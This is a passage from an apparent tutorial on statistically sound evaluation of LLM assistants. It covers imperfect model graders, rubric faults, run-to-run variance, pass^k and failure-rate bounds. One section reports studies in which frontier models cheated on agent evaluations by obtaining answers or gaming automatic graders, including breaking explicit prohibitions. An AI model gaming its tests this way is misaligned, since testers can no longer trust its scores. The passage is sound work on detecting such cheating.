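The first term covers the *n* replies that only the model graded. The other two cover the staff's sample, which contains *m*₁ good replies and *m*₀ bad ones. If the model grades 1,000 further replies and accepts 755, the standard error is 4.0 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 62% to 78%, so the shop can't tell whether the assistant meets the 75% mark. The uncorrected interval would run from about 73% to 78%, which is narrower but excludes the true value of 70%.

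Most of the uncertainty comes from the staff's small sample. If the model graded 10,000 replies instead of 1,000, the margin would shrink only from 7.8 points to 6.7. If the staff's 200 replies are a random sample, their verdicts alone give an estimate of 70% with a margin of 6.4 points, so the shop would do better to ignore this grader. A grader that accepted 98% of good replies and 5% of bad ones would reduce the margin to 3.9 points and be worth using.

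### Certifying a system with an imperfect grader

Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, turn the same reasoning into a test of whether a system's failure rate is below a limit. The tester starts by assuming that the system is not good enough and certifies it only if the evidence rules that out. For the shop, the steps are:

1. Set the limit. A pass rate of at least 75% means that at most 25% of replies may be bad.
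2. Work out what the grader would report for a system exactly at that limit. It rejects 70% of bad replies and 5% of good ones, so it would report 0.25 × 0.70 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 21.25% failures.
3. Subtract a margin for uncertainty in the grader's verdicts and in its estimated error rates. To keep the risk of certifying an inadequate system at 5%, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or about 4.0 points here.
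4. Certify the assistant only if the grader reports fewer than 17.3% failures.

The grader reported 24.5%, so the assistant isn't certified. On this grader's scale, the shop's 75% mark has become 82.7%.

Feng and colleagues also derive how good the model grader must be before using it gives a more sensitive test than the human sample alone. This depends on the sample sizes and the limit. Another approach, prediction-powered inference, adjusts the grader's average by its average error on the human-graded replies. Feng and colleagues accept that this approach often detects good systems more reliably than their own test, but they prefer theirs because it shows the tester what kind of mistakes the grader makes.

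The correction depends on the staff's verdicts being right and on the grader's error rates staying the same. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns testers not to reuse error rates measured on one model's answers for another model without justification. Suppose the shop switches to a model whose wrong replies are more persuasive, and the grader now accepts 40% of them. The share of good replies is still 70%, but the grader accepts 78.5% of all replies, and the old correction turns this into 74.6%. The new assistant therefore appears almost five points better than the old one, although the two are equally good.

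So the shop needs a new sample of human verdicts whenever it changes the assistant or the grader in a way that could alter these error rates. Collecting those verdicts takes up some of the time that automatic grading was supposed to save.

### Biased graders

The correction treats mistakes as random events with a fixed rate, but many have a cause. Human graders get tired, change their standards over time and are prone to the halo effect. Model graders are sensitive to the wording of the prompt, and are also known to favour long answers and answers that the same model wrote.

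*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on models that mark student work. In several studies, models gave lower marks than human graders did. In another, the models agreed much more with one another than with people, which suggests that they have similar marking tendencies.

In their own experiment, Baumartz and colleagues tested 523 prompt setups across 15 open models on 631 answers by German-speaking economics and medical students. Two to five people had already marked the answers on 103 criteria. When the best setup replaced one human grader, agreement within the group stayed the same or improved on 91 of the criteria. This is strong evidence that a model can replace one member of a grading panel. But finding the best setup requires human marks for comparison, and Baumartz and colleagues still consider checks against human graders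 necessary.

Combining several models helps only if their biases differ. One study in the review found that an ensemble wasn't enough by itself, but pairing two models with opposite biases improved the marks.

The shop can also test the grader for bias directly. It could add three polite but empty sentences to reply B and check whether the score rises, or have the grader mark the same reply under a reworded prompt. These are metamorphic tests of the grader, and they reveal only the biases that someone thinks to look for.

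### Rubrics that measure the wrong thing

Even an accurate, unbiased grader can't make a bad rubric valid. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) examines a 100-point rubric that three readers used to mark 30 Korean essays. The 24 essays by language models averaged 71.79 points, and the six by students averaged 53.44. Two formal criteria, correct spelling and suitable register, accounted for 44.7% of that gap. The students did better on creative content and natural Korean phrasing.

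The readers' total marks were fairly reliable, with an intraclass correlation of 0.821, but the correlation was only 0.405 for creativity of content and 0.231 for natural phrasing. A total can therefore be reliable mainly because some criteria are easy to mark. The sample is tiny, the models are old and the readers had helped to write the rubric, so the experiment provides little evidence about who writes better essays. But it shows why a tester should check the reliability of each criterion before trusting the total.

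More rubric writers should test their criteria on expert answers, as Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) did in *ClinConsensus*. They wrote 30 criteria for each of 2,500 Chinese medical cases, then asked doctors to answer 285 of the cases. Other doctors graded these answers, which met only 34% of the criteria, or about ten per case. The 11 language models they tested met 39.6–52.1%, though with a different grader. The scores alone don't show whether the models gave better answers or the long list of criteria favours answers that mention everything. Zheng and colleagues used the doctors' average to set their threshold at 10 of 30 criteria, and they say this threshold is not a safety standard for real patients.

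### Nine ways a rubric can fail

Aich, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, sort the faults of rubrics into nine types, a scheme they call RIFT. The examples below apply them to the shop:

| Fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Graders can interpret a word differently | "Is helpful" |
| Ungrounded verification | The grader has to check a fact without a source | "States the correct limit", with no policy supplied |
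| Non-atomic | One criterion combines several requirements | "Refuses the refund and gives the reason" |
| Missing criteria | The rubric leaves out something the task requires | Nothing about false promises |
| Misaligned | The criterion rewards the wrong thing | How to apply for a refund the customer can't have |
| Rigid | The criterion is needlessly narrow | "Begins with 'No, I'm sorry'" |
| Redundant | Two criteria reward the same thing | "Is courteous" and "Has a polite tone" |
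| Hackable | A reply can earn points without getting better | "Mentions the policy at least three times" |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Less essential criteria carry more points | 3 points for how to apply, 2 for avoiding a false promise |

The first three faults make verdicts harder to reproduce, and the other six make the score a poor measure of quality. Rubrics written by experts have these faults too. Aich and colleagues had a language model play a panel of five experts and judge which criteria were essential in 48 expert-written rubrics. In ten of the rubrics, the criteria the panel considered less essential tended to carry more points. These may not all be real mistakes, because the panel was a language model.

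Finding such faults automatically is difficult. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged 60 expert-written rubrics, one fault at a time, and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each version. It was right 56.7% of the time and recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier based on 17 measurements identified 75.0% of the faults, but it compared each damaged rubric with its original, which the shop can't do because it has no perfect original.

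In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) applied an earlier version of the scheme to HealthBench Professional, which has 525 conversations with 1,135 criteria written by doctors. GPT-5.4 marked 29.6% of the criteria as non-atomic, while another model marked only 11.4%. Five models hardly agreed on which criteria were faulty (kappa from 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the fault), although they agreed well when they graded replies. A single model's list of faults is therefore useful at most for choosing which criteria a person should reread.

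Dixit and Hosseini also measured how much one of the faults matters by splitting each combined criterion into separate ones, dividing its points equally and grading the same replies again. If a 6-point criterion asks for at least one of three things and a reply does one of them, the reply earns 6 points before the split and 2 afterwards. If the criterion asks for all three, the same reply earns 0 before and 2 afterwards.

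The scores moved as expected from this arithmetic. On conversations with such criteria, splitting the "at least one" kind lowered scores by 8.2 to 15.9 points, and splitting the "all" kind raised them by 18.9. The effects partly cancelled out, so averages over the whole benchmark fell by at most 2.9 points when two graders marked six models, and the models' ranking didn't change. As with the AI-written rubrics in the previous section, a fault that hardly affects a comparison between models can still make a fixed pass mark meaningless.

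Splitting isn't always an improvement. If a customer needs only one way to contact the shop, a reply that gives a phone number is enough, and it shouldn't lose two thirds of its points for leaving out the email and postal addresses. Dixit and Hosseini let clinicians decide which scoring better reflects the quality of a reply.

### Systems that work towards the score

A reply might run into the test flaws discussed so far by accident, but a capable agent may find a flaw and use it. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, searched its old test records for such behaviour. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it. In one kind, solution contamination, the model obtains information that gives the answer away. In the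 other, grader gaming, it satisfies the automatic scoring without doing the intended task.

Successful cheating was rare on two public benchmarks, where each kind found appeared in 0.1–0.3% of records. On CAISI's own version of a third benchmark, about exploiting known software flaws, the rate was 4.8%. Hamin and Edelman present these figures as lower bounds because CAISI confirmed each success by human review but may have missed others. Failed attempts were much more common. On the third benchmark, several models had exploited gaps in the same few tasks, which points to faults in those tasks as well as in the models.

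Newer models still cheat. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the British government's AI institute (AISI), reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations. All five OpenAI and Anthropic models in the institute's cybersecurity tests tried to get around the rules, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

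CAISI also found differences between models. On a benchmark of 498 programming tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed five by satisfying the tests without a real fix, while CAISI found no such case for GPT-5, o3, Opus 4 or R1-0528. These counts cover only successful cheating by older models and are too small to rank the models by honesty. But if one model cheats successfully more often than another, a tester who compares their raw scores may be rewarding the cheating.

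Even if the shop's assistant never learns that it is being scored, the developers see the scores and can produce a similar effect by accident. Suppose they try 50 prompts and keep the one with the highest score. The grader accepts 30% of bad replies, and if those are mostly the confident ones, the winning prompt may be the one that makes the assistant sound confident when it is wrong. The shop can set aside some cases and test the winning prompt on them, which reveals whether it works only on the cases used to choose it. But the grader makes the same mistakes on new cases, so detecting a prompt that benefits from those mistakes requires staff to reread a sample of the replies that passed.

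For agents, Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes in the tasks, stating in the prompt what is allowed, agreeing on common rules for each benchmark and reviewing records of what the agent did. But testers can close only the loopholes they know about, and scores from before and after a repair can't be compared. A stated rule makes a violation easier to recognise but doesn't prevent it, and the models in the British tests broke explicit prohibitions. Reviewing the records can catch tricks that nobody anticipated, but there are usually too many records for people to read, so CAISI had a language model search them first. Because that model is also a grader, testers need to measure how much cheating it misses before treating a clean result as evidence.

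## Measuring variation between runs and between cases

A grader judges one reply at a time, but another run of the same case may produce a reply that deserves a different verdict. If the shop runs the headphones question 20 times and 18 of the replies pass, the case has a pass rate of 90% instead of a single pass or fail. A tester who ran it only once would probably record a pass and miss the failures.

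The 20 replies may well all be worded differently, but most of that variation is harmless. Replies A and B differ only in wording, but reply C differs from them in quality. Testers should therefore measure how much the verdicts or scores vary, not how much the text does.

An agent's actions also vary between runs. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software* (2026), Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues asked an AI agent to create a flashcard deck called "Computer Science" in an Android app, ten times with each of two older models. It succeeded once with GPT-3.5 and nine times with GPT-4o. Some of the successful GPT-4o runs took seven steps and others eight. In one pair of logs, the only real difference was that the agent tapped the text field and typed the name in one step in one run and in two steps in the other.

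Whether a difference is harmless depends on the criteria. An extra tap doesn't matter here, but the researchers' sample test also fails an agent that takes 20 or more actions. The shop's assistant can look up an order twice without harm, but if it requests the refund twice, the shop may pay twice.

### Turning many runs into one verdict

Dobslaw and colleagues call a check on a single run an atomic oracle. An aggregated oracle applies that check to several runs and combines the results by a rule, which should follow from the requirement. In one of their examples, the response must be in JSON, a text format that other programs can read. This requirement should pass only if every run follows the format, because one malformed refund request can stop the code that processes it. A politeness requirement could pass if most runs meet it, since an occasional curt reply does little harm.

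The shop might choose these rules for 20 runs of a case:

| Requirement | Check on each run | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Any refund request is valid JSON | A program tries to read it | All 20 pass |
| The reply promises no refund outside the policy | Grader | All 20 pass |
| The reply gives a true reason | Grader | At least 19 pass |
| The reply is courteous | Grader | More than half pass |

The number of runs is part of each rule. If 1% of runs produce broken JSON, the assistant has a 90% chance of passing the strict rule with 10 runs and a 37% chance with 100. An assistant that is courteous in only 60% of runs would pass the majority rule about 98% of the time with 101 runs, so a shop that wants courtesy in 90% of replies should set the rule's threshold at 90%.

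Repeated verdicts can also vary because of the grader. Running the assistant 20 times and grading each reply once mixes the assistant's variation with the grader's, while grading one reply 20 times isolates the grader's. Testers can also combine verdicts across rewordings of a question or across several graders, but those results measure different things and should be reported separately.

Dobslaw and colleagues examined six popular open-source testing tools, including DeepEval and Promptfoo. The tools could report the share of passes over a whole set of cases, but none had an explicit way to combine repeated runs of the same case under a chosen rule. A tester can write a loop to do this in a few lines, but choosing the rule takes more thought.

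### Success at least once and success every time

Two figures summarise repeated runs, and they can be far apart. One is the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, and the other is the chance that all *k* succeed. If a case has pass rate *p* and the runs are independent:

at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

all successes = *p*^*k*

If an assistant answers a question correctly in 90% of runs, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs, but the chance that it succeeds all eight times is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If eight customers ask that question, it is more likely than not that at least one will get a wrong answer.

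Pass@k is the usual name for at least one success in k attempts, and pass^k is the usual name for success in all k. Programmers already used pass@k for code generation when *τ-bench* (2024), the customer-service benchmark discussed earlier, introduced pass^k. The names are easy to mix up. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that the older model GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single attempt but on 25% in all eight attempts, and labels the 25% "pass@8". That label must be a mistake for pass^8, because the chance of at least one success can't fall as the number of attempts rises.

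Which figure to use depends on what happens to the failures. If a programmer asks for eight versions of a function and runs unit tests on each, seven failures do little harm, so pass@k is a fair measure. A customer who receives a false promise has no such test to run, and the shop can't easily take back a refund issued in a failed attempt. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, leaves out pass@k because its intended users don't retry a task until it works. It reports the share of tasks that succeed in all five runs.

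Raising the observed pass rate to the power *k* overestimates pass^k on average. For a true pass rate of 0.9 and *k* = 8, estimates from 10 runs average 0.55 instead of the correct 0.43. *τ-bench* avoids this error by counting groups of runs. If *c* of *n* runs passed, the estimate is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from the *c* passes, divided by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. With 9 passes in 10 runs, there are 45 groups of eight, of which 9 leave out the failed run, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.2. If all 10 runs pass, it is 1. These estimates average 0.43 over many repetitions, but any one of them can be far off, so a tester who cares about *k* = 8 should run each case many more than eight times.

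### Equal averages, unequal reliability

An average over many cases hides how the failures are distributed. Here are three assistants that each pass 90% of their runs:

| Pass rates of the cases | Average | At least one of 8 | All 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case 90% | 90% | over 99.99% | 43% |
| Half the cases 100%, half 80% | 90% | over 99.99% | 58% |
| Nine cases in ten 100%, the rest 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

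For the assistant in the middle row, the figure is 1 for each case in the easy half and 0.8⁸, or 0.17, for each case in the other half, so the average is 0.58. The tester has to calculate the figure for each case before averaging, because raising the overall average to the eighth power would give 0.43 for all three assistants.

The assistants also need different fixes. The one in the last row gets the same tenth of the questions wrong every time, perhaps because its prompt leaves out the rule on gift cards, and adding that rule might correct them all. The one in the top row can answer every question but does so unreliably.

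Real systems differ in the same way. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a benchmark called Thinkingbox with 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or changing a booking. A program checks the state of the databases afterwards, so an attempt fails if the agent changes the wrong record or makes an extra change. Each of 18 models attempted each task 20 times. These are four of the results:

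| Model | Average success | Success in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 46.9% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra completes well over twice as many tasks on every attempt as Kimi-K3 does. It also nearly matches Claude Opus 5 on that measure, although its average is eight points lower. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, succeeded at least once on 89% of the tasks, so anyone who looked only at its best attempts would think it highly capable.

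The gap appears even with only three attempts. On the SWE Atlas coding benchmark, Raghavendra and colleagues found that many models solved two to three times as many tasks at least once in three attempts as they solved all three times.

A small gap can also mean that a system fails consistently. An assistant that gives reply C every time has no gap. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on analytical work in several stages, 11 of 13 agents didn't get a single task of one type right on all three attempts, and the failures recurred from attempt to attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those an agent always solves, sometimes solves and never solves. The shop could sort its refund questions the same way, then look for a missing rule or a wrong fact behind the cases that never pass, and for ambiguous instructions behind those that sometimes pass.

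### The worst of several replies

Worst-at-k extends pass^k to rubric scores, which have more levels than pass and fail. The tester collects *k* replies to each case, keeps the lowest score for each case and averages those scores over all cases. Suppose four runs of the headphones question score 1, 0.9, 1 and 0.2. The average is 0.78, but worst-at-4 for this case is 0.2. If there are more than *k* runs, the tester averages the lowest scores from every possible group of *k*. The six pairs of these runs have lowest scores of 0.9, 1, 0.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, so worst-at-2 for this case is 0.57. When every score is either 0 or 1, the lowest of *k* scores is 1 only if all of them are 1, so worst-at-k equals pass^k.

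OpenAI's HealthBench was an early example of this measure. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, worst-case performance on it was a third below the average. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) collected ten replies to each of 60 medical cases, and the models' scores fell by one third to two thirds by *k* = 10. Both results concern models from 2025, and some of the researchers on the second paper work for the company that makes its top-scoring model. Drops like these also depend on *k*, since the lowest of ten scores is usually lower than the lowest of three, so a worst-case figure can't be compared with others unless its *k* is published.

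Scoring each case by its worst run also makes the score more sensitive to the grader's mistakes. The grader in the previous section wrongly rejects 5% of good replies. If those errors are random, a perfect assistant would appear to pass all eight runs in only 0.95⁸, or 66%, of cases. Somebody should read the failed replies before concluding that the assistant is unreliable.

### Two sources of uncertainty in a score

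Most testers still report the average, and they need to know how precise it is. It is uncertain both because the shop could have written other cases, which might have been harder, and because the assistant could have given different replies to the same cases.

Let *p* be a case's long-run pass rate and μ the average of *p* over all the cases the shop might have written. The case-to-case variance *B* is the variance of *p*, which is zero if every case is equally hard. A single run scores 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p*(1 − *p*). This variance is zero for a case that always passes or always fails, and reaches its maximum of 0.25 for a case that passes half the time. The run-to-run variance *W* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*) over all cases.

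The variance of a score from *N* cases with *R* runs each follows in three steps:

1. Averaging *R* independent runs of a case divides its run-to-run variance by *R*.
2. The result for a randomly chosen case can differ from μ because the case is unusually hard or easy, and because its runs were lucky or unlucky. By a rule called the law of total variance, the two contributions add up to *B* + *W*/*R*.
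3. Averaging *N* independently chosen cases divides that sum by *N*.

variance of the score = (*B* + *W*/*R*) ÷ *N*

The standard error is the square root. With one run per case, only the sum *B* + *W* matters, and for pass/fail results it always equals μ(1 − μ), because *W* is the average of *p* minus the average of *p*², or μ − (*B* + μ²). The three assistants with a 90% average therefore have the same sum, 0.09, but split it differently:

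| Pass rates of the cases | *B* | *W* | 100 cases, 1 run | 100 cases, 10 runs | 1,000 cases, 1 run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every case 90% | 0 | 0.09 | 3.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Half 100%, half 80% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 3.0 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Nine in ten 100%, the rest 0% | 0.09 | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.9 |

The last three columns give the standard error in percentage points. Repeating runs greatly reduces the error in the first assistant's score but doesn't reduce it in the third's. Adding new cases reduces the error for all three, and for a fixed number of runs it reduces the error at least as much as repetition does.

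To estimate *W* from real results, the tester computes *p*(1 − *p*) from each case's observed pass rate, multiplies it by *R*/(*R* − 1) and averages over the cases. To estimate *B*, the tester subtracts *W*/*R* from the variance of the observed pass rates, because chance makes the rates differ even when all cases are equally hard. With only one run per case, *R* − 1 is zero and the tester can't separate the two sources of variation.

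The formula assumes that the shop wants to know how its assistant handles refund questions in general. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) distinguishes this from measuring performance on a fixed list. If the assistant only ever had to answer the same 12 questions, *B* would drop out of the formula because no other cases would matter, and enough runs could make the score as precise as the shop wanted. For refund questions in general, knowing the 12 pass rates exactly would still leave uncertainty about all the other questions.

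Milletarì and Kundu also warn that extra runs can't correct an unrepresentative mix of cases. In their example, an agent succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. The plain average is 50%, but if three quarters of requests are for the harder task, users see a success rate of 35%.

### How much repetition helps one model's score

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured both variances for 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode. They ran each model five times on each problem with each of two prompts, for a total of 15,840 runs, and LeetCode's judge decided whether each program was correct.

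Repeating the runs helped little. Even infinitely many runs would remove only *W* from the formula, and *W* was about a third of *B* for the median model. The variance with one run was therefore 1.34 times what it would be with infinitely many, so repetition could narrow the confidence interval by at most 1 − 1/√1.34, or 14%. For the model that benefited most, the limit was 23%. Repetition helped so little because, on average, a model either passed all five runs or failed all five on 79.7% of the problems.

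Repeated runs can mislead if the tester counts each one as an independent trial. GPT-4.1 passed about 60% of 495 runs, five on each of 99 problems. Treating those runs as independent gives a 95% interval 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is about twice as wide (18.2 points) if the tester wants the pass rate on programming problems of this kind in general, and about half as wide (4.1 points) if the tester wants the pass rate on exactly these 99.

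When Zhou and colleagues ranked the models using correct intervals, 12 of the 15 pairs of neighbouring models were too close to tell apart, including those within the top three.

New cases give more precision per run, but somebody has to write them and check the criteria. Zhou and colleagues derive the number of runs per case that gives the most precise score for a given budget:

best *R* = √[(*W* ÷ *B*) × (cost of a case ÷ cost of a run)]

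If a refund case costs the shop $20 to write and a graded run costs 20 cents, the cost ratio is 100. With *W* ÷ *B* at 0.34, the median in the experiment, the best number of runs per case is about six. Precision changes slowly near that number, so four or eight runs would do nearly as well. The shop should still measure its own *W* ÷ *B*, and two or three runs per case are enough for a rough estimate.

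### Comparing two models

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Across many benchmarks and more than 100,000 pairs of models, run-to-run noise was usually larger than case-to-case noise, so averaging several runs could make a test much more sensitive. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 percentage points for a simple comparison with one run per problem to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem and averaging over many runs reduces the required difference to between two and four points.

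Most of the apparent conflict arises because the two variances describe different things. Zhou and colleagues' 14% concerns one model's score, while Wang measures the difference between two models' scores on the same cases. Hard cases lower both scores, so much of the case-to-case variation cancels when the tester subtracts one from the other. Random variation between runs doesn't cancel because it is independent for each model, so the two run-to-run variances add.

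Suppose half of the shop's 100 cases are easy and half are hard. The old assistant passes 95% of runs on easy cases and 10% on hard ones, and a new one passes 97% and 14%. Their averages are 52.5% and 55.5%.

| | *B* | *W* | Standard error, 1 run per case | Standard error, 20 runs per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old assistant's score | 0.18 | 0.07 | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |
| Difference between the two | 0.0001 | 0.14 | 3.8 points | 0.9 points |

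Twenty runs barely improve the estimate of the old assistant's score, but they reduce the standard error of the difference between the two assistants' scores from more than three points, which is the true gap, to less than one point. The same data can therefore support both papers, and the shop should decide which figure it wants before deciding how often to repeat its runs.

Lowering the temperature also reduces *W*, and Zhou and colleagues set it to 0.3 for most models. Wang finds that run-to-run noise tends to be larger than case-to-case noise at temperatures from 0.7 to 1, but case-to-case noise was larger at 0.2 on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Many current models don't let the tester lower the temperature, so Wang's result for 0.7 to 1 is probably the better guide to them.

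The benefit of repeating runs also depends on the spread of difficulty. Luck has little effect on scores when models pass some problems every time and never pass others. Zhou and colleagues point out that repetition would help more on a benchmark with many cases near a 50% pass rate.

Comparing models case by case doesn't guarantee a clear winner. Zhou and colleagues' ranking used paired comparisons and still left the order of most neighbouring models unresolved. Two models with similar averages may fail on different problems, and then less of the variation cancels than in the shop's example. In Wang's example, two models never vary between runs, and one answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly while the other answers 52. Repeating the test would always produce the same scores, but another 100 questions could easily reverse the order.

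### Errors that more data can't reduce

Both calculations treat the grader and the prompt as fixed, although the tester could have chosen others. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, includes the variance from these choices. In tests on safety ratings and political ideology, the usual standard errors were 53–70% smaller than the corrected ones, so a normal report would have understated the uncertainty by a factor of roughly two to three.

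The choice of grading model was often the largest source of variance. On 141 replies from a safety benchmark, differences between three graders, including their disagreements over particular replies and prompts, made up 73% of the variance of the average score. The wording of the grading prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, and rerunning the same grader on the same replies contributed almost nothing.

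Collecting more cases can make this problem worse. In simulations with data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two replies is better, Messing calculated ordinary 95% intervals from one grader and one prompt. The intervals contained the average over all graders and prompts about 95% of the time with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000. The extra comparisons narrowed the interval, but it was still centred on the estimate from one grader and one prompt.

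Using several graders reduces this error. In the safety example, three graders and three prompts cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost, and a design that cost 120 times as much reduced it by only another five percentage points. Averaging doesn't remove mistakes that all three graders share, so the shop still needs its staff's verdicts. Messing's intervals also account for graders nobody has tried yet, so the intervals are too wide for a shop that has settled on a particular panel.

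Some published benchmarks report intervals that account for even less variation than the usual ones, because they measure only how much the score changes when the same tasks are run again. On the leaderboard of Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests agents that work through a computer's command line, the published intervals separate four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. When Messing added the variation between tasks and between the programs that connect each model to its tools, none of the 16 pairs was clearly separated.

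## Deciding whether a system passes or has got worse

Suppose the shop rewrites its prompt, and the assistant then promises a forbidden refund in 2 of 300 runs. To decide whether to release the new prompt, the shop needs a tolerance as well as a failure rate with a confidence interval. The tolerance is the failure rate, or the drop in quality, that the shop declared acceptable before testing.

### Setting the tolerance

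The tolerance should depend on how much harm a failure does. If the assistant answers 2,000 refund questions a month and a false promise costs $80 on average, a failure rate of 1% means 20 false promises and $1,600 a month. A shop willing to lose that much in return for automatic answers has a tolerance of 1%. It might set 0.1% for disclosing another customer's order, which does more harm, and 10% for a curt reply, which does less.

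The shop has to choose these figures before it sees any results, because a team that has just measured a rate of 1.5% and wants to finish is likely to find it acceptable. Whoever is responsible for the consequences should make the choice. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) has the workflow's owner set a maximum rate for each kind of critical error. Commey recommends starting from the current system's performance and working out what its failures lead to. In practice, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, each project relies on its own judgment, so "passed" can mean very different things in different projects.

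*CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on testing systems trained by reinforcement learning, distinguishes between tolerance and confidence level, which are easy to confuse. The tolerance is how much failure the shop accepts, and the confidence level is how sure it wants to be that failures stay within it, given a limited number of runs. For example, a shop can be 95% confident that its assistant fails less than 1% of the time.

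### Why "all tests green" stops working

Many teams release only when every test passes. Suppose the shop has 200 tests, each of which passes in 99% of runs, independently of the others. The chance that all of them pass is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. The other 87% of suite runs contain at least one failed test, even though nobody has changed anything.

If the assistant gets worse and each test passes only 98% of the time, 98% of suite runs are red. The developers see red almost every day in both situations, so they learn very little from the colour. Each test would have to pass in 99.97% of runs for the suite to be green 95% of the time.

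Flaky tests are a milder version of this problem in ordinary software. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a report on software for testing agents, cites research in which 2–16% of test failures in large projects were flaky. Developers mostly rerun the failed test. Some also quarantine flaky tests so they can't block a release, or ignore those that rarely fail, according to *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021).

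Haben, Habchi and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Discerning Flaky from Fault-triggering Test Failures*, studied these practices at Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's browser. Its test system reruns a failed test up to five times. If any rerun passes, the system labels the test flaky and lets the build through. In one example, a test of printing an oversized graphic timed out after 31 seconds and then passed in 15. The developers explained that the test requires so much memory that the graphics process sometimes crashes. A user who prints a similar page might well see the same crash.

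Flaky tests also find real faults. Across 10,000 builds, more than a third of the faults that Chromium's tests caught came from tests that had been flaky at some point. Haben and colleagues found that relying on prediction methods that recognised flaky tests with 99.2% precision would have led developers to dismiss about 76% of those faults. Research on Firefox cited in *230,439 Test Failures Later* (2024) found that reported crashes rose dramatically when developers ignored flaky failures.

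These figures probably understate the danger for language models. Haben and colleagues count a fault only if the test failed on every rerun, which excludes intermittent faults, and most of an assistant's faults are intermittent. Suppose the assistant makes a false promise in 20% of runs. Under Chromium's rule, a test blocks the release only if it fails six times in a row, which happens with probability 0.2⁶, or about once in 15,600 builds. Even an assistant that fails half the time passes in 98% of builds.

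If the shop retries a case until it passes, the pass rate measures the chance of at least one success in six attempts, but the customer gets only one attempt. Rerunning a case is still a good idea if the shop counts every result, including failures.

### A ceiling on failures

To compare a failure rate with a tolerance, the shop can calculate a one-sided 95% upper bound. This is the failure rate at which a result as good as the observed one, or better, would turn up only 5% of the time. If *n* independent runs contain no failures, the bound *U* solves (1 − *U*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives:

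*U* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 300 runs, *U* is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer, a shortcut known as the rule of three. When some runs fail, statistical software finds the bound by the same reasoning, under the name Clopper–Pearson:

| Failures in 300 runs | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |

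The new prompt therefore hasn't met a tolerance of 1%, even though its 2 failures put its observed rate below that. With 300 runs, a prompt meets that tolerance only if it has no failures.

This strict rule also rejects many good systems. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the tolerance, completes 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. With 2,000 runs, the shop could allow up to 12 failures and still keep the bound below 1%, and the same assistant would pass about 79% of the time.

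A low tolerance for failure takes many runs to verify. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examined eight suites of prompts that try to elicit harmful output. Seven have at least the 299 prompts needed to support a claim that the rate of harmful output is below 1%. None is large enough to support a claim of below 0.1%, which would take more than 2,995 prompts, since the largest has 2,100. A model that produces harmful output 0.1% of the time would produce none on a suite of 313 prompts 73% of the time.

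The shop has to fix the number of runs in advance, a point *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) makes about checks on detectors of AI-written text. Otherwise the shop can repeat the whole test until the assistant passes. An assistant that fails exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing a set of 300 runs without a failure, but about a 40% chance of doing so at least once in ten sets.

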